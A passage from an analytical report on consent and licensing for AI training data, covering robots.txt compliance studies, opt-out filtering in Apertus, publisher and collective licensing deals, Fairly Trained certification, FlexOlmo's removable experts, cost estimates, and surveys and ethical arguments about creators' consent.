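Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users. Such signals weaken the argument that people who don't opt out have agreed to training. Suppose two shopkeepers never look at the AI settings of their online shops, and one uses Shoptet, which refuses training by default, while the other uses a platform without that default. An opt-out rule treats only the second as having agreed, although neither made a decision.

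Longpre and colleagues explicitly decline to infer consent from a missing restriction. Lawenda points out that the owner of a small site may set no restrictions because they want AI search tools to find it, and his data don't measure what owners prefer. Some owners who set no restrictions would agree to training if asked, but the files don't show which owners these are and which have never heard of crawlers or have a host that gives them no choice.

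A developer could likewise argue that a default chosen by Shoptet doesn't show that any shopkeeper minds, and it is legally unsettled whether such a default counts as a refusal. Shoptet does show the setting to its customers, who can change it, and about 1% of its shops carry a line that permits every use. But a developer who dismisses the default as too weak to be a refusal would find it hard to explain why silence is enough to give permission.

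Even a site owner who writes a robots.txt file by hand may be deciding for people who were never asked, because sites often contain work that belongs to others. A forum's file covers thousands of people's posts, and a magazine's covers photographs by freelancers.

Lawenda suggests that platforms could ask each new customer whether to opt out, as Cloudflare has done for new domains since July 2025. This would probably produce fewer opt-outs than opting them out by default, but each answer would be better evidence of what the owner wanted.

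### Whether crawlers obey

The most detailed test comes from Duke University. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, analysed visits to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025, including visits by 130 bots that identified themselves. They ran the controlled experiment on only one busy site. After recording normal traffic, they tried three stricter robots.txt files for two weeks each. The first set a 30-second delay between page requests, the second disallowed everything except one folder, and the third disallowed the whole site. Eight bots, mostly from search engines, were exempt from the last two.

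The table shows what share of each crawler's requests followed the rules. When the whole site was closed, crawlers were allowed to request only robots.txt.

| Crawler | Company | Promises to obey | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
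| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, did not crawl the site at all when all of it was closed to them. GPTBot may have scored poorly with the second file because it had not yet read the change, since many bots recheck robots.txt only occasionally. Some of the other low scores may come from impostors, because any scraper can give a false name. Kim and colleagues included bots that made as few as five requests under each file, so a few percentages may be based on very little traffic.

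According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. The Duke file gave Googlebot access to nearly everything, so Applebot's 4% probably doesn't reflect violations of the file.

A test by Liu and colleagues supports that interpretation. They set up two small sites, one whose robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers and one whose file disallowed a list of AI crawlers by name, and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted. Seven complied, including Applebot, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider fetched robots.txt but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it.

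Smaller services obeyed robots.txt much less often. Liu and colleagues also asked apps in ChatGPT's store to fetch pages from the closed sites and identified 23 outside crawlers that fetched them. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one consistently read and obeyed it. These crawlers fetch pages to answer a user's question, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how crawlers that collect training data behave.

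Both tests work only for crawlers that identify themselves. According to *terms.txt*, Cloudflare documented in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler. A company could collect training data from such sites in the same way, and a site's logs might show only what looked like an ordinary browser.

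An AI developer could also get the pages from somebody else. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it covers only direct scraping. The most important case is Common Crawl's archive, which keeps copies of pages whose owners objected only after its crawler had visited.

### How Apertus applies opt-outs to old crawls

The team behind Apertus, the Swiss language model, tried to fix this by applying today's objections to yesterday's pages. For the first version of the model, the filter worked as follows:

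1. The team ranked web domains by how much text they contributed to FineWeb and to FineWeb-2, its counterpart for other languages, and took the top million from each.
2. In January 2025 it downloaded the current robots.txt file from every one of these domains that still responded. Because of overlaps and dead sites, this gave fewer than two million files.
3. It searched the files for rules aimed at a list of AI crawlers.
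4. If a page was closed to them, it deleted every copy of the page from crawls going back to 2013.
5. It kept the rest, including pages from sites whose robots.txt file it couldn't get.

This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. For example, if a newspaper blocked GPTBot in 2024, its articles from 2015 were also removed from the training data. This filtering goes considerably further than most countries' laws would require or most developers usually go, and the removal experiments showed that it reduced capability only slightly.

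The last step favours the developer, however. A blog that closed in 2020 has no robots.txt file in 2025, so its old posts stay in the corpus and its author can no longer object this way. The filter also searches for crawler names, but 81% of opt-outs on the Czech list in October 2026 relied mainly on Content Signals, so a filter that checks only crawler names would miss most of them.

When Xu and colleagues filtered MINT-1T, a huge collection of web pages with their images, for version 1.5 of Apertus, the amount of data they would lose depended heavily on how they treated domains with no robots.txt record. They chose to exclude only pages from domains known to have opted out, which removed about 2% of the collection. A strict allow-list would have kept only domains for which they already had a robots.txt record from FineWeb, and would have discarded about 96%.

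Both rules use the same records, but they differ over the roughly 94% of the collection for which the team had no record either way. The exclusion rule treats this material as permitted, and the allow-list treats it as forbidden. Many of these sites might have had no restrictions if the team had checked. But the 2% figure counts only known objections, and most sites were unchecked, so it doesn't show that 98% of the owners were willing.

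Even the allow-list is much weaker than opt-in. It would admit a site if the team had seen its file and found no objection there, whether or not anyone had agreed to training. A rule that required agreement would presumably have left less than 4%.

Xu and colleagues couldn't apply either rule to some image datasets. These datasets record where an image file is stored but not the page on which it appeared, and the storage company usually doesn't own the image. The team notes in its records that opt-out filtering isn't technically possible for these datasets. A photographer whose own website blocks every AI crawler could still have pictures in one of them.

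## How opt-in, paid licences and certification work in practice

An opt-in rule requires somebody to agree, whereas an opt-out rule treats silence as permission. Publishers and platforms, rather than individual writers, have signed most of the known licences. Whether they asked their writers first has depended partly on contracts that predate AI training.

### Direct deals with publishers and platforms

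In late 2024, HarperCollins arranged to license a limited number of older non-fiction books to an AI company, but only if each book's author opted in. The company pays $5,000 per title, which author and publisher split equally, according to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation. The Bookseller reports that the licence runs for three years. The company also agreed not to scrape pirate sites, and to stop users from retrieving more than 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book.

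HarperCollins probably needed authors' permission to license their books. The Authors Guild says trade publishing contracts usually cover books and excerpts and reserve all other rights to the author. For that reason, it thinks half the fee is far too much for the publisher.

Other publishers hold broader rights. Arcadia Publishing, which specialises in small-town history, told its authors that their contracts already allowed such a licence but let them opt out. Most authors who stayed in received $340 per book, according to The Romance Studio's *Arcadia Publishing Strikes Controversial AI Deal, Offers Authors Payment and Opt-Out Option*, which retells a Slate report.

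The academic publisher Wiley argued against giving authors any choice. A spokesman quoted by The New Publishing Standard said that case-by-case options would support AI developers' "specious claim that licensing is not scalable". On that reasoning, licensing scales because nobody has to ask the authors, so it is a poor way to get their individual consent.

Bloomsbury took the opposite approach with its academic and professional books. *Bloomsbury Explores AI Licensing* (Hershberger, 2025) reported that the publisher was inviting authors to opt in before it had finalised a deal. This lets Bloomsbury offer only the work of authors who agree, though they may have to decide before they know who the buyer is.

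*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) examined 24 major deals and found that only seven paid the people who created the material. Google, for instance, pays Reddit $60 million a year, and the users who wrote the posts get none of it. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive 25% of the revenue from its deals, a share they won through their union.

| Seller | Did the writers have a choice? | Known payment to writers |
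|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins | Yes, opt-in | $2,500 per book for three years |
| Bloomsbury | Yes, opt-in | No deal yet in August 2025 |
| Arcadia | Yes, opt-out | $340 for most books |
| Wiley | No | None, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
| *Le Monde* | Their union negotiated | 25% of revenue |
| Reddit | Only by accepting its terms of service | None |

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger sample of 73 publicly announced deals. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with creators, and the price was undisclosed in 57. The 15 deals with a public price and no revenue sharing totalled $677.3 million, while the only revenue-sharing deal with a public price was for $2,500.

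Jia and colleagues conclude from this that creators' documented royalties round to zero. The comparison may be unfair, because $2,500 is exactly what a HarperCollins author gets for one book. If that is the source of the figure, they have compared the price of one title with the total value of other contracts.

A developer may also sign a deal without thinking it needs permission. Reema Selhi, who represents visual artists, told a UK parliamentary committee that many agreements with image banks and publishers are "content deals rather than copyright licences". The buyer may mainly want clean files, reliable labels and regular updates, which it would have to pay for even if training on the public copies were lawful.

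### Collective licences

Writers and small publishers rarely have enough text to interest a large developer. Rights societies, which already collect fees for photocopying and similar uses, propose to combine these writers' and publishers' work and sell access to it under one contract.

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) developed the British version with a publishers' society and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS). The scheme began in March 2026, according to the Copyright Agency (2026), an Australian counterpart of the CLA. Its first phase recruits publishers. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* describes an online store where AI companies will be able to get the works for a fee.

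Participation is voluntary. The law firm Wiggin explains that a publisher chooses which works to include and which uses to allow. A publisher might allow retrieval, in which an AI system looks up a text to answer a question, but refuse training. As with direct deals, how much say an author has probably depends on her contract with the publisher.

Progress has been slow. The CLA originally planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, ALCS could not yet estimate what writers would earn, according to News Sniffer's *Collective licence to ensure UK authors get paid*. Authors seem interested, as 81% backed collective licensing in a members' survey by ALCS (2025).

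Existing collective licences that allow some uses of AI may not cover training. The CLA had already changed its workplace licences to let employees paste published works into AI prompts, but Wiggin notes that those changes excluded training. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center has a separate licence for training, which Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* lists alongside the British scheme.

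### Paid crawling

A website can also quote a price to a crawler. Cloudflare began testing a system for this, called pay per crawl, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, the server returns the error code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. If the crawler's operator is willing to pay, the crawler repeats the request with a line accepting the price and receives the page. Cloudflare then bills the operator and passes the money to the site.

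Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which launched in September 2025, allows more kinds of deal. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms. The terms can require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an AI system uses the work in an answer. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, can negotiate for its members. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium supported RSL at its launch, but no leading AI developer had agreed to pay by then.

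These systems make payments cheap to process, but the site still decides on behalf of its users, as with robots.txt. If a forum doesn't hold the right to license its users' posts for training, the fee buys only access. Developers may also have little reason to pay for an article if another site has copied it and left it open to crawlers, as the removal experiments showed with *The New York Times*.

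### Contributing one's own text or speech

The clearest consent comes from people who write or record something specifically for a training set. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) gives OpenAssistant, WildChat and Mozilla's Common Voice as examples. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated about 161,000 chatbot messages for OpenAssistant. WildChat gave people free access to ChatGPT if they let researchers publish their conversations. Common Voice collects recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, which other volunteers check.

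All of these contributors could know what their words were for, but they wrote little text by pretraining standards. Even at a generous 200 tokens per message, OpenAssistant has about 32 million tokens, less than a hundredth of 1% of the cleaned Common Pile. A dataset this small is more useful for post-training, where a few thousand good examples can change how a model behaves. WildChat also contains ChatGPT's replies, so its users' consent covers only their own messages.

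Kandpal and Raffel point out that opt-in at web scale would require people to go back and offer what they have already written. *The Third Option* (2026) reports that campaigns to get them to do this are expensive and that it is uncertain how many authors would join. It proposes asking researchers to opt in when a journal accepts their paper, through an optional addition to the publishing agreement. This would make asking much cheaper for new papers but wouldn't help with papers already published.

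### Fairly Trained's certificate

A buyer can't easily tell whether a model's developer kept to its licences. Fairly Trained, a non-profit that the composer and former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex founded, offers a certificate meant to solve this problem. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* lists four acceptable kinds of data:

- work that a rights holder has provided for training under a contract
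- work under an open licence that suits the use
- work in the public domain everywhere in the world
- work that the developer owns

Developers seeking Fairly Trained certification can't rely on fair use. They must also show how they check the rights to their data and keep records of what went into each model. Fairly Trained reviews a written submission, asks for more information if necessary, and reassesses the certificate every year. Depending on the developer's revenue, a submission costs $150 to $500 and the certificate another $500 to $6,000 a year.

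Any models used to produce synthetic data, and any third-party models the developer uses, must meet the same standard. That would rule out CommonCanvas, whose captions came from a model trained on scraped images, and much of MixtureVitae. A generator like Firefly could qualify through its stock contracts, but not with Midjourney pictures in its training set. The requirement that public-domain works be out of copyright worldwide would probably exclude talkie, since some books from 1930 are still under copyright in Europe.

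The standard is looser about who must agree. A licence from a record label or stock library counts as consent, even if the artists had no say. Fairly Trained acknowledges in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that creators disagree about this, and says it wanted first to distinguish companies that license data from those that scrape it and claim fair use.

Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters* names KL3M, from 273 Ventures, as the first certified large language model. KL3M's corpus consists almost entirely of government documents, so it qualified even though hardly any individual authors had consented. Certification is also little guide to quality, since the KL3M corpus produced the weakest model in the smaller controlled comparison.

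Few developers have followed. Fairly Trained launched with nine certified companies in January 2024 and added five more that March, but its list had only 13 entries in December 2025. KL3M was still the only language model, and nearly all the others made music or voices. Bria, the image company, had been among the first nine but was no longer on the list. That doesn't necessarily mean it broke the rules, since a company can decide not to renew.

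The main weakness is that Fairly Trained can't verify everything a developer tells it. In an interview with Scientific American, *This Computer Scientist Seeks a Future Where AI Development Values Copyright*, Newton-Rex called much of the process "trust-based" and said, "We don't come in and dive into your systems". A developer could omit a dataset from its submission, and a supplier could falsely claim to own the work it licensed. Fairly Trained also expects certified companies to report changes to their practices, though it can withdraw a certificate if it learns of a problem.

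Buyers also need to check what the certificate covers. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that an image generator may combine three models, and that a developer can apply to certify just one of them. A certificate for the model that draws the picture does not cover the model that interprets the prompt.

### Withdrawing a work after training

An author may withdraw her consent to training, or a licence may expire. Deleting her book from the dataset keeps it out of future models but doesn't change a model already trained on it, because the book's influence is spread across billions of weights and mixed with that of the other training data. If a model is trained in the second year of a three-year licence, it is therefore unclear what should happen to the model once the licence expires.

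Programmers can ask to have their code removed from The Stack, a dataset of code, through a page called "Am I in The Stack?". They enter a GitHub username, see which of their projects the dataset contains and file a removal request. The BigCode project, which runs the dataset, leaves those projects out of the next version. The dataset's terms require everyone who downloads it to switch to the newest version. But removal doesn't change models already trained on an earlier version, and copies of the code in other people's projects may remain.

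Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a language model from which an owner's data can be removed after training. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router chooses which of them process each token. Normally one developer trains all the experts together on pooled data. In FlexOlmo, each data owner trains one separately:

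1. The developers train an ordinary model on public text and give every owner a copy.
2. Each owner adds a second expert to the copy and trains only that expert and its part of the router on its own data. Everything from the public model stays frozen.
3. The owners send back their experts, not their data, and the developers combine them into one model.
4. If an owner withdraws, the developers delete its expert and its entry in the router. They don't need to retrain the rest.

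Because the public model is frozen, all the experts adapt to the same model. In a trial with four experts, the average score was 46.7% with this method and 38.8% when the owners trained their experts without it. The public model alone scored 36.9%.

The final version started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. The team added experts for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit, each trained on 50 billion tokens. These are some of the results, in percent.

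| Tests | Public model | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| MMLU | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Maths | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Average of all 11 groups | 42.4 | 52.4 |

The average score rose by 10 points, a 24% increase over the public model. (Shi and colleagues report 41% in their summary, which doesn't match their averages.) Maths and programming account for half of the gain, and developers can already get plenty of openly licensed code. So the result is stronger evidence that the method works than it is for the value of private archives.

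Keeping the data separate lowered performance somewhat. In the four-expert trial, FlexOlmo scored 47.8%, while an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the pooled data scored 51.5% but used twice as much computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo and half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3%.

When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. Removing an expert is a much stronger form of withdrawal than deleting files from a dataset, because none of the remaining weights were trained on the withdrawn text. But only whole experts can be removed. If a newspaper trains an expert and one of its journalists objects, the newspaper has to retrain that expert without her articles. That would take 50 billion tokens instead of more than a trillion, which is still far too much to do for each objection.

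Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the owner's text. Shi and colleagues gave three models the first 32 tokens of 10,000 maths documents and tried ten times to make them reproduce what followed. They recovered 1.6% of the documents from a model trained conventionally on the maths data, 0.7% from FlexOlmo and 0.1% from a model not trained on them. They recommend extra privacy protection for sensitive data.

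The FlexOlmo team simulated all seven private collections with data it already had, and no outside data owner took part in the experiment. The team trained the public model on Common Crawl text. FlexOlmo would therefore let a newspaper with its own expert module withdraw, but not the millions of people whose pages were used to train the public model.

### What it would cost to pay everyone

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to hire people to write a model's training text from scratch. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that writers produce 30 words a minute, without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Under these assumptions, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150.

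Even so, the text for each of the 64 language models studied would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. For GPT-4, it would have cost about 300 times as much. Data costs were also compared with annual revenue for ten developers, and for three of them the data would have cost more than a year's revenue.

By the same method, 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, would cost $24 billion. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words, which would take 6.25 billion hours to write. But a developer who licenses existing text doesn't pay by the hour, and the total depends heavily on the unit of payment. The table applies several prices to those 11.25 trillion words. The last row assumes 500 words per page and an invented price of a tenth of a cent.

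| What the developer pays for | Price per unit | Number of units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of writing, at the median minimum wage | $3.85 | 6.25 billion | $24 billion |
| A novel's length of text, at Arcadia's price | $340 | 161 million | $55 billion |
| The same, at the Anthropic settlement's price | $3,000 | 161 million | $480 billion |
| The same, at HarperCollins's price | $5,000 | 161 million | $800 billion |
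| A web page, each time a crawler fetches it | $0.001 | 22.5 billion | $23 million |

The settlement in the third row, which ended a lawsuit over pirated books, was approved in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). Publishers Weekly reports that the money was for using illegal copies, not for training, so the amount is only a rough guide to what a licence would cost.

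The larger totals are unrealistic because nobody would pay book prices for forum posts. Those prices make more sense for books. Licensing all 196,640 titles in Books3 for three years at $5,000 each would cost $983 million. If the books average 70,000 words, they contain about 18 billion tokens, or roughly 0.1% of the corpus in the example. The richest developers could afford the licences, but most universities and start-ups could not.

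The writing-cost estimate could be too low as a guide to fair payment, because careful work costs much more than fast typing. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* spent $32 million on its fifteenth edition, about 400 times what Kandpal and Raffel's method gives. The estimate could also be too high, because an author who licenses a book can license it again to another developer, so no single buyer needs to cover the whole cost of writing it. Repeating text also lowers the bill. If training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on new text, a developer could license 3.75 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, for $6 billion instead of $24 billion.

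Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as an alternative to paying in advance. Suppose a developer set aside $1 billion and divided it equally among the 11.25 trillion words. The author of a 2,000-word blog post would get 18 cents, probably less than it would cost to find her and send the money.

### Owners who can't be found and owners who refuse

Price is only part of the difficulty. Meta argued in court that it would have to negotiate individually with millions of authors, which it called "practically impossible". *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), which Meta funded, likewise describes a duty to license every piece of content as a major barrier to AI development. But people with no stake in Meta's business report some of the same problems.

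Nobody has a complete list of who owns which works. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, writes on Techdirt that the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works, and that ownership information online is often missing or impossible to verify. Web pages can name their author in a hidden tag, but Kandpal and Raffel note that few do, and a name alone isn't enough to pay someone. Under a strict opt-in rule, a developer has to leave out any work whose owner it can't find, even if that owner would have agreed.

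Checking a dataset before buying it also adds to the cost. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that buyers can't judge a dataset without seeing it, but could copy it after seeing it. Buyers and sellers therefore rely on trusted intermediaries, which take a share of the payment and have little interest in small collections.

Hold-outs, people who refuse to sell or demand a very high price, should be less of a problem for an AI developer than for a railway builder. A railway needs every plot along its route, whereas a developer can usually replace one book with another. The Norwegian models, for instance, did about as well without the few newspapers that the team removed after objections. Refusals matter more when a few owners control most of the text on a subject, or when so many people refuse that the developer runs out of substitutes.

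The harder problem is that many owners would neither refuse nor answer. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) concludes that no licensing market could cover most training content, however well it worked. It proposes that companies selling access to models trained on public content pay a percentage of their EU revenue into a fund for creators, publishers, libraries and other institutions. The European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) reports that a committee in India has suggested a single national licence and payment.

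Open Future's plan would avoid millions of negotiations by dropping the requirement for individual permission. Creators would have a right to payment that they couldn't waive, but they could no longer opt publicly available work out of training. To keep it out, they would have to put it behind a paywall or other access control.

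## Whether consent makes a model legitimate: surveys and arguments

A levy like the one Open Future proposes would pay creators without requiring their consent. Whether that is enough depends on what developers owe the people whose work they use. Surveys can measure opinion on this question, but they can't settle it.

### Polls of the public

Most people tell pollsters that AI companies should ask or pay for training data, but the results depend heavily on the sample and the wording. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and developers. Recruitment was through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, so the respondents were largely self-selected.

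Three other polls had sponsors with a stake in the answer. YouGov questioned 2,221 UK adults for an academic publisher, according to InPublishing's *Cambridge University Press & Assessment releases survey results*. The record industry's trade body commissioned the poll described in Music Week's *BPI survey reveals fans want greater transparency over AI-generated music*. CCIA, the technology trade body that called it impractical to license every web page, paid for the poll reported in its *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026).

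| Respondents | Question, in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loakman and Lin's public sample | Should companies be able to train on publicly available data without explicit informed consent? | 90% no, 4% yes |
| Loakman and Lin's AI researchers and developers | The same | 64% no, 31% yes |
| UK adults (YouGov) | Should AI companies pay for the creators' content they have used? | 67% yes, 9% no |
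| Music survey (BPI) | Should AI use an artist's music or vocals without permission? | 78.5% no |
| UK voters (CCIA) | Should the UK let AI models learn from publicly available online content? | Supporters lead by 14 points |

The first and last questions cover nearly the same material, but the answers point in opposite directions. Loakman and Lin asked about companies and mentioned consent, which hints that it is missing. CCIA's summary refers to models that "learn" and mentions neither consent nor money. The samples also differ, so wording may not explain the whole contrast. Familiarity with AI seems to matter too. Among AI users, CCIA found supporters ahead by 37 points. If these users are the 68% of voters who said they use AI assistants, the remaining third must be against by about 35 points.

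IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) reports that 88% of online respondents to a UK government consultation wanted developers to license copyrighted works in all cases, while 3% backed the opt-out scheme the government preferred. The 88% figure is much cited, and *Dream machine* (2026), a book on AI and the creative economy, names a chapter after it. But people choose whether to answer a consultation, and the government said the result partly reflected the large response from creators. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*, over 3,000 of the roughly 11,500 responses used template letters. The figure is therefore strong evidence of what organised creators want but weak evidence of public opinion.

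### What writers and artists would accept

Writers overwhelmingly want developers to ask permission, but many would grant it on the right terms. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports results from 13,574 members of ALCS, the British authors' society. Permission mattered to 91% of them, fair payment to 96% and credit to 87%. More than three-quarters didn't know whether a developer had used their work. ALCS's *A Brave New World* adds that writers who lack this information often "don't know how to feel about it".

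University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a 2025 survey of 258 novelists and 74 agents, editors and other publishing staff. Of all respondents, 86% preferred an opt-in rule with payment. If the law offered only an opt-out, 93% of the novelists would probably or definitely use it. But 48% of the novelists wanted a writers' union or society to handle AI licensing collectively, so at least two in five gave both answers. These novelists might license their books through a body they trust, even though they would refuse a company that used them without permission.

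Brand, Carrera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI*, wrote to about 6,000 authors published by the MIT Press and received more than 850 replies. Half were open to licensing on conditions, typically payment and reliable credit, and about a tenth were undecided. Only 3% accepted training with no consent, payment or credit, and another 3% required only credit. The remaining third or so were presumably opposed.

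Artists disagree more about payment than about disclosure. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) tabulates answers from about 250 artists, 81% of whom wanted developers to disclose their training images in detail. Asked what compensation would be fair, 25% chose some kind of revenue share and 9% a flat fee. Another 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody used the work for profit, and 20% would donate it freely.

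Most of these surveys asked about permission, payment and credit separately, so they don't show how many creators would accept one in place of another. The MIT Press replies come closest to showing this, and very few of those authors were satisfied with credit alone. Some of the artists seem to care more about who profits from a model than about whether they get a share.

Most of the programmers in these surveys are in Loakman and Lin's group of AI researchers and developers, who were much more willing than the public to accept training without consent. Loakman and Lin suggest this is because they know how slow and expensive licensing is, and because many have well-paid jobs that depend on building models quickly.

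### What people do

People can support consent in a survey without giving anything up. More than half of Loakman and Lin's public respondents used chatbots, so at least two in five both used one and objected to training without consent. They may lack a good alternative, because the best chatbots all come from developers that train on unlicensed data.

*Generative AI and Artists* (Wang, Bell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether buyers would pay more if artists benefited. The study asked 168 people to choose between pieces of AI-generated wall art that differed in price, material, artistic style and what the artist received. People valued a picture more if the artist earned a royalty whenever someone used her style, or if the AI used no artist's style at all. A flat fee for training, which is closer to what HarperCollins pays its authors, had no effect distinguishable from zero. The study is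 weak evidence that customers would pay extra for a consented model, because nobody spent real money, the study described each arrangement to people beforehand, and it varied how artists were paid rather than whether they had given permission.

The evidence of what contributors do is better. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied Unsplash, a photo site whose licence already lets anyone use most of the pictures commercially. In August 2020, Unsplash released 25,000 nature photographs as a dataset that companies could use to train AI. Contributors with pictures in the dataset then left at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40% relative to contributors with no pictures in it.

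Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and people with several pictures in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as people with one. The effect grew about two years later, when image generators became widely known. Photographers who also posted on Instagram didn't slow down there, so they hadn't just lost interest in photography. Peukert and colleagues estimate that releasing the whole catalogue for commercial AI would have halved the supply of new pictures, though the estimate extrapolates a long way from a dataset of 25,000 images.

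These photographers had agreed to almost any use, and many still objected to this one. The study can't show how many would have agreed if Unsplash had asked them first.

### The argument for a duty to ask

The usual argument is that developers should ask people's permission before training on their work, for three reasons. People have a claim over what they make. They published it before anyone could foresee generative AI, so publishing it didn't amount to agreeing. Training on it may now take away their livelihood.

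Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, bases the first step on labour. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Locke, who held that people own their labour and so acquire a claim to what they mix it with. Goetze concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft, and that many other AI applications may as well. This kind of claim is wider than copyright, because a scholar who signed her copyright over to a journal would still have a claim based on having done the work.

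An essay from the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, makes the second point, that people who uploaded their work before they had heard of generative AI can hardly have consented to it, even tacitly. On the third, *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that a model trained on a creator's lifetime of work can imitate her style and voice without copying her word for word, and so endanger her income. In the Cambridge survey, 39% of novelists said that AI had already reduced their income.

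Some people appeal instead to the customs of their own communities. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier kinds of reuse followed social norms developed over many years, which AI developers side-stepped. One artist interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) compared scraping to "tracing", or copying another fan artist's drawing without consent or credit, which is taboo among fan artists. But they freely trace templates shared for that purpose. Their rule depends on how the maker meant the work to be used, which matters little in copyright law.

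Being asked may also matter for its own sake. In a discussion on Leiter Reports' *Should book authors consent to having generative AI train on their work?* (2025), an academic complained that the publisher Taylor & Francis had made the decision for all its authors without even telling them. The academic said they might well have agreed if asked.

The step about harm is the weakest, because requiring permission does little to prevent the harm. An illustrator who refuses still competes with generators trained on the work of people who agreed, and the best licensed image models are only a couple of years behind. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a thread with the blogger jefftk, called permissions "only a temporary solution" because the stock of freely usable art will keep growing. Lost income is a good reason to compensate or support illustrators, but a consent rule wouldn't stop them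 from losing customers.

### Objections and replies

Many people object that humans don't need permission to learn. As jefftk observes, people learn from each other's work without consent all the time. The Prindle essay describes a philosopher who assigns her students her own essay on how to write. Her essay shapes everything they write afterwards, but she doesn't own their writing.

*Inspirational responsibility, intellectual property, and AI training* (2026) replies that human creators are answerable for how they use other people's work and AI models are not, so society could restrict AI training without restricting human learning. This reply seems incomplete, because the company that chose the training data and the user who wrote the prompt can both be answerable. Scale is a more convincing difference, since a single model can serve millions of customers at once, while a student becomes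 one more competitor after years of study. But this is an objection to competition, which asking permission doesn't prevent.

A second objection is that much of what a model learns is facts and styles, which nobody owns. Desai and Riedl criticise the copyright industry for expecting payment for almost every use, including "non-expressive" ones that don't pass on an author's wording to readers. Artists were divided in the survey of about 250, where 44% thought that AI art in their style should be their property and 36% did not. A style can be worth money without being owned, as a chef's technique can. Wang and colleagues found that people would pay $4.67 more on average for wall art in a named artist's style.

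Someone could accept that nobody owns a style and still argue that a developer should ask before copying a work, since it has to copy the whole work to learn the style. But this argument makes the duty to ask depend on a technical step that most artists probably care about much less than the imitation.

The third objection is that the public benefit of AI can outweigh a refusal. Desai and Riedl warn of gridlock, in which so many owners hold a veto that useful research never happens. This is part of their case for letting developers ignore opt-outs on the open web. For books, they propose a secure library where researchers could train models without receiving the texts. Part of the fee would go to authors, who apparently couldn't refuse to let their books be used.

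*Copyright and AI in the UK opting-in or opting-out?* gives the benefit argument a narrower role. It would let developers do research without permission before a product reaches the market, but would then require licences that give creators a fair share. *ARTificial*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, raises a different objection, that stretching copyright to cover generative AI would hold back innovation and still fail to secure consent, credit or payment. Someone could accept this argument about copyright and still believe that developers ought to ask for consent.

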